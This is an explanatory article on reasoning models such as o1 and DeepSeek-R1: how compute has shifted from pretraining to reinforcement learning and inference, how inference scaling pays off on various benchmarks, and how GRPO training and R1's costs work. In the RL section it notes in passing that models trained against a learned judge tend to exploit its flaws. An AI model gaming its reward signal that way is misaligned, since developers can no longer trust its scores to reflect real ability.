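# Reasoning models and the shift of AI computing from pretraining to reinforcement learning and inference

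## What changed when AI developers began training models to reason?

A reasoning model is a language model that its developer has trained to write out a long chain of thought before it gives an answer. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024, and its rivals soon followed. Answers improved, especially in mathematics and programming. The method also changed how developers use their compute, meaning both computing work and the chips that do it. Until then, a developer who wanted a stronger model mostly assembled more chips and trained a bigger model on more text. Reasoning models also improve when developers use more compute for practice after that training and for longer reasoning when the model answers. People have argued ever since about whether this frees the strongest models from giant clusters of chips or only shifts spending on chips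 elsewhere. The argument matters to governments as well as companies because the United States has based part of its policy toward China on the assumption that chips determine who leads in AI.

### From raw text to an answer

The Chinese company DeepSeek has described how it made its reasoning model R1 in far more detail than its American rivals have given for theirs, so R1 is a useful example. Its training began with 14.8 trillion tokens of text from web pages and e-books, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, on average a little less than a word.

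In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a passage. The model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which start out random. The training software compares each prediction with the token that really came next, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right token more likely. After a vast number of these adjustments, DeepSeek had a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, that could continue almost any text plausibly. The model had also picked up a good deal of mathematics and code, but DeepSeek had not yet trained it to work through problems carefully.

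Engineers measure training computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter for each token of training text. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for any one token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The training used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips for a little under two months, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The largest training runs of 2025 probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, about thirty times as much as DeepSeek-V3, according to an estimate cited in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

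Those chips formed a training cluster, in which fast connections let them train one model together. A 2026 Yicai (第一财经) article on China's opportunities in the age of inference, *推理时代，中国算力的机会在哪里*, compares such a cluster to a dragon boat with tens of thousands of paddlers. They all have to keep the same beat, and if one falls behind, the rest have to wait.

DeepSeek then trained the base model with reinforcement learning (RL), using problems with answers that a program could check, such as a mathematics question with one numerical result or a coding task with a set of tests. The model wrote sixteen complete attempts, called rollouts, at each question. The training software scored the rollouts with simple rules and adjusted the model's parameters to make high-scoring ones more likely. Although nobody supplied worked examples of good reasoning, accuracy on the AIME, a hard American mathematics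 exam, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The model's responses also grew steadily longer, with more checking and more changes of approach. These figures come from an experimental version, R1-Zero, which tended to mix Chinese and English in the same chain of thought. DeepSeek put the released R1 through further rounds of training, partly to make it readable.

Developers used RL before reasoning models. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) traces the standard recipe for post-training (everything a developer does to a model after pretraining) back to OpenAI's InstructGPT of March 2022, which ended with an RL step. The reward in that step came from a second model trained on people's comparisons of answers. With reasoning models, RL on problems with checkable answers became the central part of post-training.

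The last stage is inference, which means running the trained model. A user types a question, and software splits it into tokens. The model processes the whole question and then generates its output one token at a time, using its active parameters again for each new token. This takes about two operations per active parameter, or some 74 billion FLOP per token for R1. Unlike an ordinary model, a reasoning model generates hundreds or thousands of tokens of working before it starts its answer. The user may never see this working. OpenAI, for example, chose to show o1's users only a summary. According to a count by the research group Epoch AI, cited by Yicai, reasoning models write about eight times as much as ordinary ones on average.

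Inference does not require all of a company's chips to work in step. Yicai compares it to a restaurant chain, which can open as many branches as it can afford once the menu is fixed, without any branch waiting for another. The chips a company uses to run its models, called its inference fleet, can be in different cities. Training also involves inference, because a model has to generate each rollout before the rollout can be scored. Much of the computing that developers count as RL is therefore the same kind of work as answering users.

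### What people believed until 2024

For years, the most reliable way to improve a model was to do more pretraining. Researchers had worked out scaling laws, which describe how a model's predictions improve as its training compute grows. *o1 a technical primer* describes these laws as a rate of exchange between compute and better predictions. Models that predicted better had also tended to perform better at nearly everything else.

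Training became very expensive. When asked whether GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said it had cost more, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said models then in training cost closer to $1 billion. *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* (Lyons, 2025) includes both remarks. Training clusters also grew. In December 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that a model near that year's top level was "supposed to require" about 16,000 chips, and that the clusters then starting up had closer to 100,000. He was reacting with some surprise to a model that had needed far less, and Willison (2024) quotes his comment in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*.

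These facts suggested that capability came from pretraining compute, that pretraining had to happen in one tightly connected cluster, and that a developer who could not buy tens of thousands of the best chips would therefore fall behind and stay there. One weakness in this reasoning, even then, was that better algorithms kept lowering the compute required for any given level of capability. The usual reply was that the leaders could use the better algorithms too, on more chips.

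US export controls rested partly on this belief. In October 2022 the Commerce Department limited China's ability to buy or make certain high-end chips. It gave military applications as the reason in its announcement, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*. At a briefing days later, officials tied the controls to a new aim, to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies, according to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022). A lead in chips secures a lead in AI only if the best models need large numbers of the best chips. The research firm Rhodium Group, in *Silent Saboteurs*, identifies this as a core assumption behind the controls. The controls also had other grounds, since the same rules covered supercomputers and chipmaking equipment.

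### o1 and its chart

OpenAI introduced o1 on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (large language models). The announcement has two scatter plots near the top that people in the field still reproduce; Lambert put them at the front of a university talk in November 2026. Both plots show o1's accuracy rising with compute on the AIME, a fifteen-problem qualifier for the US Mathematical Olympiad, with a single try at each problem. The left plot shows the compute OpenAI used for RL, and the right plot shows the compute o1 used while answering.

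The horizontal axes are logarithmic, so each step to the right multiplies the compute by a fixed factor rather than adding a fixed amount. A steady climb on such an axis means that every further gain of, say, ten percentage points takes several times as much compute as the one before. Pretraining had long followed a similar pattern, and developers had paid for the extra compute anyway. OpenAI printed no quantities on the compute axes, so outsiders could see that accuracy rose with both kinds of compute but not how much compute a given gain required.

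GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading ordinary model at the time, solved on average 12% of the 2024 AIME problems, while o1 solved 74%. o1 reached 83% with a majority vote among 64 attempts at each problem, and 93% when a trained scoring program chose among 1,000 attempts. Longer chains of thought and multiple attempts both use more compute to produce one answer, an approach called inference scaling (or test-time scaling).

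An exam like the AIME is close to the best case for this method, because every answer is a number that a program can check. In OpenAI's own comparison on open-ended work, human judges clearly preferred the early version, o1-preview, to GPT-4o in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not in some language tasks. Two years later, the gains look broader. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, thinks that inference scaling has probably sped up the progress of AI capabilities in general.

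OpenAI also said that the limits on scaling this approach "differ substantially from those of LLM pretraining". The company did not list those limits, but how each stage works suggests some of them. Pretraining needs text and one tightly connected cluster. RL needs good problems with reliable scoring, plus an enormous number of rollouts, which separate copies of a model can generate in parallel. Longer answers need chips for as long as people keep asking questions. The total amount of computing could still be large.

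Compute has since shifted from pretraining to post-training, which includes RL. Lambert reproduces SemiAnalysis estimates that, for OpenAI and Anthropic combined, pretraining fell from 67% of compute in early 2024 to 7% in the last quarter of 2026, while post-training rose from 5% to 55%. These are outside estimates, and because total compute grew quickly, the amount used for pretraining may not have fallen. Still, a shift this large is hard to attribute to error.

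### R1 turns a technical change into a dispute

For four months this was mostly a subject for specialists. Ball (2025) recalls in *What DeepSeek r1 Means* that many observers assumed OpenAI's method was years ahead of anything abroad. Then, on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which matched or nearly matched o1 on tests of science, mathematics and programming. DeepSeek let anyone download the model's parameters, published much of the method, and charged about one twenty-seventh of OpenAI's price to use the largest version. By 26 January its app was first in Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting the company's value by roughly half a trillion dollars.

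The release was more politically charged because it came a week after the outgoing Biden administration published its AI Diffusion Framework, a plan to govern access to AI chips worldwide. Rhodium Group describes US policy as going "from extreme confidence to creeping self-doubt" within that week. Commentators asked whether the export controls had failed, and some asked whether large-scale compute still mattered.

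Much of the shock came from a figure of about $5.6 million, DeepSeek's estimate of the cost of training V3, a non-reasoning model that shares R1's base. The figure had been public since December. V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, against 30.8 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and Karpathy thought V3 looked like the stronger model, so the pretraining was efficient. R1 showed that a second company could independently develop reasoning like o1's within months, though DeepSeek had not yet published what this extra step cost. The public treated the two results as one story about a cheap Chinese model, but either could have been true without the other.

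Ball concluded that the controls had not failed. He agreed with critics that the step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model is an algorithm, and that no export rule can stop capable researchers from discovering one. But DeepSeek had trained on chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rules, and these came very close to the chips the US government meant to withhold, so he argued that R1 was a poor test of what a real shortage would do. More important, in his view, the controls were never likely to stop one company from reaching one benchmark score, and their purpose is to deny China the computing base to run AI for millions or billions of people. Rhodium Group reached a similar conclusion because it expected developers to use DeepSeek's savings to build larger models, not to cut their budgets.

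### Three questions about compute

Developers need compute for a model's final training run, for research, and for running the finished model for all its users. A critic who pointed to V3's 2,048 chips and a defender who pointed to the chips needed for a billion users could both be right, because the critic was describing the first use and the defender the third. Epoch AI separates these uses in *Keeping up with the GPTs*, which notes that developers with little compute find it harder to train bigger models, run experiments and serve many users.

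**The final training run** produces the released model. Headlines usually quote its cost, such as the $5.6 million for V3, which DeepSeek's report says excludes earlier research and experiments. The compute for a final run can shrink even while a company's compute needs grow. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that this happened at OpenAI, whose spending on compute for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

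**Research** includes the experiments before a final run, the generation of training data, and models that are never released. It usually costs much more than the final run itself. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs accounted for only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, compared with 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. The error bars are wide. The shares also measure spending, which somewhat overstates how much computing goes to research, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run. Companies that follow the leaders might skip some research by learning from what the leaders have already tried. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle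 the question.

**Serving** is inference for users, and unlike a training run, it has no set end. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI has around one billion users and split its compute about evenly between serving and research and development in 2025. A long answer might run to 10,000 tokens, including the reasoning. At R1's roughly 74 billion FLOP per token, about 4.4 billion such answers would require as much arithmetic as all of V3's pretraining. That is between four and five answers for each OpenAI user.

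## How much capability does longer thinking buy, and can it replace a larger training run?

A developer that cannot afford a larger model can let its existing model work longer on each question. How well this substitutes for training depends on the task and how the model uses the extra compute. On some tests, scores stop rising after a few thousand tokens, while on others they are still rising after ten million.

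### Ways to spend compute on one answer

The simplest way to use more computing at inference is a longer chain of thought. Each new token can build on everything the model has written so far, so the model can notice a mistake or abandon an approach that isn't working. This works well only if RL has taught the model to use the extra length. The chain is also limited by the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute let models work for millions of tokens. Its software made this possible by replacing the older part of each transcript with a summary once the text passed 130,000 tokens. Even then, a single attempt usually stops improving at some point. The blogger joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*,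 points out that making more attempts, each shorter and separate, can get past that plateau.

Making many attempts is easy, but someone or something then has to pick the right one. On the AIME, o1 gained more from a scoring program than from a vote, though the program also had more attempts to choose from. The method of choosing matters because many tries can make a correct answer likely even when each try rarely succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a problem the model solves only 1% of the time, 100 tries give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 tries give 99%. With a perfect checker, such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs, the model's expected score equals that chance.

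Voting helps much less with a problem the model rarely solves. If the model gives the right answer 1% of the time and one particular wrong answer 5% of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. Voting therefore helps when the right answer is already the model's most common one, and it stops helping once the most common answer is clear. An imperfect checker also limits the gain from more attempts. Suppose it accepts every right answer and one wrong answer in a hundred, and the model is right once in a thousand tries. Only about one in eleven of the accepted answers will be right, however many attempts the model makes.

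The British tests measured how much a checker helps. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions from many academic fields, models could submit answers repeatedly. Repeated submissions raised their success rate by 25 percentage points when the software reported whether each answer was correct, compared with 9 points without this feedback. Even the 9-point gain overstates the benefit to a user, because the researchers gave credit if any submission was right, and a user without an answer key has to choose one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most of the tests. The drop was largest in medicine, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it. Success rates in software repair did not drop, because the models kept a correct fix once they had it.

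Search applies the same idea within a single attempt. Software scores unfinished solutions, discards the weak ones and extends the promising ones, much as a chess program does with possible moves. This requires a reliable way to judge unfinished work, which is easier to find for a board game than for written reasoning. Snell, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, used a learned scoring model to guide search on competition mathematics. Search helped on harder problems, but on easy ones, using a lot of compute for search could produce worse results than plain repeated sampling, because the search found steps that scored well but were wrong. DeepSeek tried tree search while developing R1 and dropped it, partly because a model has far more possible continuations at each point than a chess player has moves.

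The newest method is to give a job to several agents, meaning copies of a model that can use tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* gives the example of Anthropic's research assistant, whose multi-agent version beat a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's own evaluation but used 3.75 times as many tokens. Epoch AI attributes many of the gains from such systems to the extra tokens.

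Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher, tried to separate the effect of more agents from the effect of more tokens. Clark (2026) reports the results in *Import AI 475*. A team of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total to match one agent, but could finish in about half the time because the agents worked in parallel. Ord describes the effect of team size with an exponent, λ. Multiplying the number of agents by N helps only as much as giving a single agent N^λ times the tokens. For the four-agent team, λ is about 0.5, since 4^0.5 = 2. Across the data, ten times as many agents help as much as three to five times as many tokens. At the lower end of that range, a hundred agents would finish a job in about a tenth of the time one agent needs, using about ten times the tokens.

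Teams therefore mainly use extra compute to finish sooner. Naam (2026) reaches a similar view in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* and adds that on harder problems the gains from extra agents shrink very quickly and may stop. The obvious counterexample is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which many people credit to a large swarm of agents, although nobody has shown what one agent with the same token budget would have done. Some of the current losses may come from poor coordination, and Clark expects better returns as developers learn to organise teams. For now, a developer who is not in a hurry gets more from one agent with a large token budget, at least until that agent's performance plateaus.

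### What a hundredfold increase buys

The best-known measurement is the right-hand plot in OpenAI's o1 announcement. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), which discusses Ord's reading of that plot, o1's score on the AIME rose from roughly 20% to roughly 80% with about 100 times more inference compute. On the plot's logarithmic scale, that is about 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase, so reaching 80% took about ten times as much compute as reaching 50%.

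Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* found the same straight line for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on competition mathematics, with a gentler slope. The British tests of 2026 extend this evidence to harder and more practical work. The researchers gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens than evaluators normally allow. The table compares the gains in these tests with the earlier ones, in points per tenfold increase in compute.

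| Test | Increase in compute per task | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (high-school mathematics) | 100 times | 60 | 30 | Epoch AI |
| MATH level 5 (high-school mathematics) | 30 times | 28 | 19 | Ord |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 10 times | 11.7 | 12 | McFadyen and colleagues |
| TerminalBench (command-line computer tasks) | 1.4 times | 1.3 | 9 | McFadyen and colleagues |
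| Humanity's Last Exam | 78 times | 11.9 | 6 | McFadyen and colleagues |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 1.9 times | 0.3 | 1 | McFadyen and colleagues |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 625 times | 0.3 | 0.1 | McFadyen and colleagues |

So the well-known slope of 30 points is unusually steep. The FrontierMath figure is also uncertain, since it comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. TerminalBench looks flat only because evaluators already allow it a large token budget, which the researchers raised by less than half. All six models were still improving when they reached the token limit.

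HealthBench scores really are flat. Every model reached its plateau within the usual 16,000 tokens, and allowing hundreds of times more made almost no difference. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* also found little or no benefit from reasoning on GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative fiction. About a tenth of the benchmarks with suitable pairs of models showed essentially no improvement. This is probably because a story is much harder to score in training than a mathematics answer. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord similarly describes the gains from RL, and to a lesser degree from inference scaling, as limited to a subset of abilities. Some results don't fit the scoring explanation well. For example, Epoch AI mentions a test of open-ended, creative answers on which o1 beat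 GPT-4.5, a much larger model known for its writing.

One plausible reason the line is straight where it holds is that the problems in a test differ enormously in difficulty. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10 chance of solving some problems on a single try, a 1 in 100 chance with others and a 1 in 1,000 chance with the rest. With a good checker, each tenfold increase in attempts brings roughly one more group within reach, so the score rises by a similar amount each time. The line bends when only problems with almost no chance of success remain. This is a simplification, because real models do more than repeat independent attempts, but it shows how gains can stay steady until they approach a limit.

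Ord told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that an early version of OpenAI's o3 had written roughly an encyclopaedia's worth of text to solve one puzzle.

### How much of the progress came from longer answers

Reasoning models have parameters changed by RL, and they also write much more than their predecessors. Which of these differences made the models more capable matters to a developer with little compute, because improving the parameters takes compute once, while longer answers take more compute every time the model is used.

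Epoch AI estimated the combined benefit of reasoning training and longer thinking by calculating how much training compute an ordinary model would have needed to match a reasoning model's score. It based the calculation on an S-shaped curve relating training compute to test scores, fitted to a family of ordinary models such as OpenAI's GPT series. It estimated that matching o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, would have taken about nine times as much training compute as GPT-4o had used. Across three mathematics and science tests, the central estimate was about ten times, within a range from one to a hundred. Yet the reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than the ordinary ones.

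This tenfold figure, which researchers call a compute-equivalent gain, applies to tests that suit reasoning and would be close to one for GeoBench. It also depends on guesses about which ordinary model each reasoning model was built from. Much of the gain requires extra computing each time the model answers, so it is not equivalent to getting a tenfold larger training run with no added computing.

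Ord tried to separate the improvement that comes from longer reasoning from the improvement at equal length. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at several lengths of reasoning, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its base. The 3.7 scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of tokens. Ord extended this line back to the number of tokens the older model used. The gap between the line and the older model's score at that point is the improvement at equal length, and the rest of the improvement comes from writing more tokens.

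On MATH level 5, RL added 6 percentage points at equal length, and reasoning chains up to 30 times longer added another 28, or 82% of the total gain. Longer chains accounted for 63% of the gain on GPQA Diamond (15 of 24 points) and 92% on a practice version of the AIME (45 of 49 points). The AIME split is probably too extreme, since a score cannot follow a straight line all the way down to zero, but Ord found that longer chains still accounted for most of the gain when he used a curved line.

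Epoch AI had earlier split the credit about evenly between training and longer thinking, by testing the same reasoning model with its extended thinking switched off. Its result conflicts with Ord's less than it seems to, because even with thinking off, the newer model wrote two to three times as much as the older one, and Epoch AI's method credits that extra length to training. The two also use different units, since Epoch AI measures gains in equivalent training compute and Ord in percentage points. Ord's split is the better guide to what an answer costs, but it doesn't show that training mattered little, because without RL the older model could not have made good use of 30 times more tokens. All of this evidence comes from one pair of models, now nearly two years old.

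Another objection to the conclusion that progress now depends on ever more expensive answers comes from Epoch AI, which argues that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. At each model's prices, the cost fell roughly threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that such costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year. Part of that general decline may reflect small models that do better on benchmarks than in real work.

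*Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* (2026) argues that a model is simply doing a bigger job if it spends ten times more tokens on work that would take a person ten times longer. Inference scaling should instead mean a rise in cost relative to what a human would charge for the same work. This correction is fair for long software projects, where much recent progress lies, but it applies less to Ord's data, in which the tests stayed the same and only the answers grew longer. In a more recent post, Ord asks whether ten times the tokens help an AI as much as ten times the hours help a person. If they help it less, people will keep an advantage on sufficiently long jobs, even with an unlimited budget for AI.

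### The exchange rate between training and inference

If training and inference both raise performance, more of one should make up for less of the other. The cleanest measurement of this tradeoff comes from Hex, a board game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of the board. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) trained many small networks to play it. Each network chose its moves by search, so Jones could vary the compute used during play as well as during training. Ten times more training compute could replace about fifteen times more compute during play. At that rate, a player with a hundredth of the training needs about 225 times the search to play equally well.

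The figures for language models are rougher. Epoch AI has estimated that matching the gain from 100 times more training compute takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* groups published test results by training compute and tokens used. On one test of reasoning over long documents, models with about a tenth of the training compute needed about ten times as many tokens to reach the same score. These rates all apply to training as a whole, which until recently was mostly pretraining. A given increase in RL compute alone appears to replace much less inference, as Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*.

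DeepSeek-V3, for example, took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain and uses about 7.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to produce a 1,000-token answer. At such a rate, a hypothetical model with a hundredth of the training compute, 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, would need 1,000 times as much compute per answer, or about 7.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, to match it.

For a single answer, the rival's total is about a hundredth of the larger model's. But every answer adds to the rival's bill a thousand times faster. The totals meet at the number of answers N where the training saved equals the extra inference:

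N = (3.3 × 10²⁴ − 3.3 × 10²²) ÷ (7.4 × 10¹⁶ − 7.4 × 10¹³) ≈ 44 million

The small model uses less compute overall than the larger training run until it has produced 44 million answers. At 10,000 answers, which would be plenty for a research project, it uses about a hundredth as much. At a billion answers it uses more than twenty times as much. With Jones's more generous rate, the break-even point rises to about 200 million answers. For a training run a hundred times the size of V3's, with ten times as much compute per answer, Epoch AI's rate puts the break-even point at about 440 million answers, which is less than one for every two of OpenAI's users.

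This calculation assumes that a FLOP costs the same in training and in answering. Generating text usually uses a chip less efficiently, so the larger run would become the cheaper option sooner. The small model would also take a long time to answer. If it had a tenth of V3's active parameters, it would need to write about ten million tokens per answer, the most that the British researchers allowed on FrontierMath. Running many copies of the model in parallel would shorten the wait but lose some efficiency.

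The exchange rate between training and inference also holds only within a range. MIRI draws combinations of the two that give equal performance as L-shaped curves. Near the corner, a developer can trade one for the other at a reasonable rate, but along the upright arm even enormous amounts of inference save almost no training. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes the same limit in its definition of a model's cost-efficiency. This is the least spending needed to reach a chosen score, which is finite only if the model can reach that score at all.

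Snell and colleagues found that limit in real models. They compared a small language model that used extra inference compute with a model about 14 times larger that answered directly, keeping total compute equal. The extra inference was often the better use of compute on questions where the small model already had some success, but it helped very little on the hardest questions, where the larger model did better.

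### What a smaller model can make up

DeepSeek-V3 used about a thirtieth of the training compute of the largest runs of 2025. At the rates above, a model of its size would need between 30 times (by MIRI's comparison) and 160 times (by Epoch AI's estimate) as much inference per answer to close that gap. A company or a government can easily pay for that much inference on a few thousand valuable answers, such as mathematical proofs or attempts to find a flaw in a piece of software, but nobody could offer it as a free service to a billion people. These valuable tasks are also the ones with the best checkers.

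Closing the gap this way also assumes that the leading developer doesn't give its own model more time to think. It can use the same methods, usually with a model that benefits more from them. When McFadyen and colleagues compared three successive generations of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the newer ones generally gained more from large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones mostly continued to improve. Newer models also solved a wider range of tasks on all six benchmarks compared this way, but they solved familiar tasks with fewer tokens on only four. Extra thinking thus brings a small model closer to what a leading model does on an ordinary budget, but if both models get the same larger budget, the gap may even grow.

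Some tasks remain beyond a model no matter how long it thinks. One of the British tests simulates a 32-step cyberattack and allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model in that test, stopped improving at a low level well before its tokens ran out. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released about seven months later, also levelled off, but only after completing most of the steps. Epoch AI accepts in its reply to Ord that further RL has let models do tasks that no amount of inference could have achieved before.

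Training also partly determines how long a model can usefully think. Tillman distinguishes models that improve only up to the longest effort they made on any task in training from models that keep improving beyond it. The ability to keep improving is more recent, and developers are still learning how to produce it. A small developer whose model lacks it has to pay for very long rollouts in training before users can benefit from very long answers.

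Companies that use AI, unlike those that develop it, can get around part of the problem by mixing models. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had teams of agents rebuild the database program SQLite. In some runs a leading model did everything, while in others it planned and a cheaper model wrote the code. The quality was similar, but the mixed runs cost far less. Cursor was testing its own product on a single project, but the result suggests that small models can do much of the work in a large job when a leading model directs them, though a developer still has to train that leading model.

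## How does reinforcement learning work, and does it stay cheap as it grows?

A model makes good use of a long answer only if its developer has trained it to reason, and most of that training is RL. For the first reasoning models, RL added little to the cost of training. DeepSeek used about a twentieth as much chip time to turn its base model into R1 as it had used to train the base model. Developers have increased RL greatly since then, and for some models it now takes more compute than pretraining did. Beyond that point, doing ten times more RL makes the whole model cost nearly ten times as much to train.

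### One training step

DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO ("policy" is the field's word for the model in training). In each step, the model wrote 16 rollouts, or attempted answers, for each of 32 questions, making 512 in all. Software then scored the rollouts. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, a mathematics answer earned 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 if it did not, and a second score rewarded the right format.

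A score means little by itself, since almost any rollout will be correct on an easy question. GRPO therefore measures each rollout against the others on the same question. The result is the rollout's advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₁₆)) ÷ std(r₁, …, r₁₆)

Here rᵢ is the score of rollout i, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the sixteen scores spread around their mean.

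Suppose 4 of the 16 rollouts are correct, and ignore the format score. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The software then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the four correct rollouts more likely and those in the other twelve less likely. If only one rollout were correct, its advantage would be about 3.9, so a rare success has a strong effect. But if all sixteen are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from rollouts the developer has paid to generate.

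The adjustment aims to raise the average of the following quantity over all the rollouts:

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β × drift

The ratio ρᵢ is the probability that the model would write rollout i now, divided by the probability when it actually wrote it. The ratio matters because DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and used them for sixteen successive updates, so by the last update the model differed slightly from the one that had written them. Making a good rollout more likely raises the quantity, but only until ρᵢ reaches 1 + ε, so a few lucky answers can't change the model too much at once. The last term, weighted by β, penalizes the model for drifting away from an earlier version of itself.

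PPO, an older method, evaluates rollouts using a second model, usually about as large as the one being trained. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory and computation but requires several rollouts for every question.

### Where the chips spend their time

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the experimental version, for 10,400 steps. Each step used 512 rollouts, for a total of about 5.3 million. Each rollout could be up to 32,768 tokens long at first and 65,536 later.

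The common claim that RL is mostly inference is true of chip time, but generating tokens accounts for only about a fifth of the arithmetic. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter. Learning from that token takes about six, as in pretraining, and the check for drift takes roughly another two.

Generating rollouts takes most of the time because chips generate text inefficiently. For each new token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and it can't start on the next token of a rollout until it has finished the last. Memory bandwidth, the speed of that reading, is usually the limit, and much of the chip's capacity for arithmetic goes unused. During an update the rollout already exists, so the chip can process all its tokens together. Large-scale training typically runs at 30–40% of a chip's top speed, according to Epoch AI. If the updates and checks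 run at 35% and generation at 5%, generation takes nearly two thirds of the chip time. The 5% is only an illustration, and developers can raise it by generating many rollouts at the same time.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, therefore treat generation as the main limit on RL. They measure a training budget in total rollouts, which is the number of questions per step times the rollouts per question times the number of steps. In experiments that took about 120,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200s, they found that the best number of rollouts per question rises with the budget and then levels off. On their easier problems it levelled off at 512, far above the 16 that DeepSeek used.

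A larger group can help on difficult questions because the model needs at least one success to reinforce. If it solves a problem once in a hundred tries, a group of 16 has only a 15% chance of containing a success, while a group of 512 has a 99% chance. But Cheng and colleagues found that the best group size levelled off sooner on the hardest problems, so adding rollouts doesn't fully solve the problem.

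A larger model uses more compute per token, so the same compute budget allows fewer rollouts and updates, according to *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026). Scoring can also take a noticeable share of the compute, especially if another large model does it. DeepSeek scored most of R1's reasoning with simple programs, partly because models trained against a learned judge tend to exploit its flaws.

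Because rollouts don't depend on one another, developers can put generation and updating on different chips. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) divided their chips into generators and trainers. The trainers sent out new parameters as soon as they were ready, and the generators kept producing rollouts without waiting for a whole batch to finish. This setup reduced idle time, and it also lets some developers spread RL over chips in several places.

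### What DeepSeek paid for R1

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours. Training R1 took about 80 hours on the same chips, or 41,000 chip-hours, and preparing written examples for it took another 5,000. The total is 147,000 chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that is $294,000.

DeepSeek reported just under 2.8 million chip-hours for V3, which was built from the same base, or about $5.6 million at the same rental rate. So R1 added about 5% to the cost of the model it started from, for a total of about $5.9 million. RL also needed a smaller cluster of 512 chips, a quarter of the number that trained V3.

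Both figures cover only the successful runs. R1's total excludes DeepSeek's first experiments with its RL method, which used a smaller model with 30 billion parameters and Nvidia's older A100 chips. The V3 figure leaves out earlier research, and heise online's *DeepSeek* concludes that this figure is probably only a small part of the full bill. Neither figure includes salaries. The rent is also hypothetical, because a company that owns its chips has to buy them whether or not a particular run succeeds.

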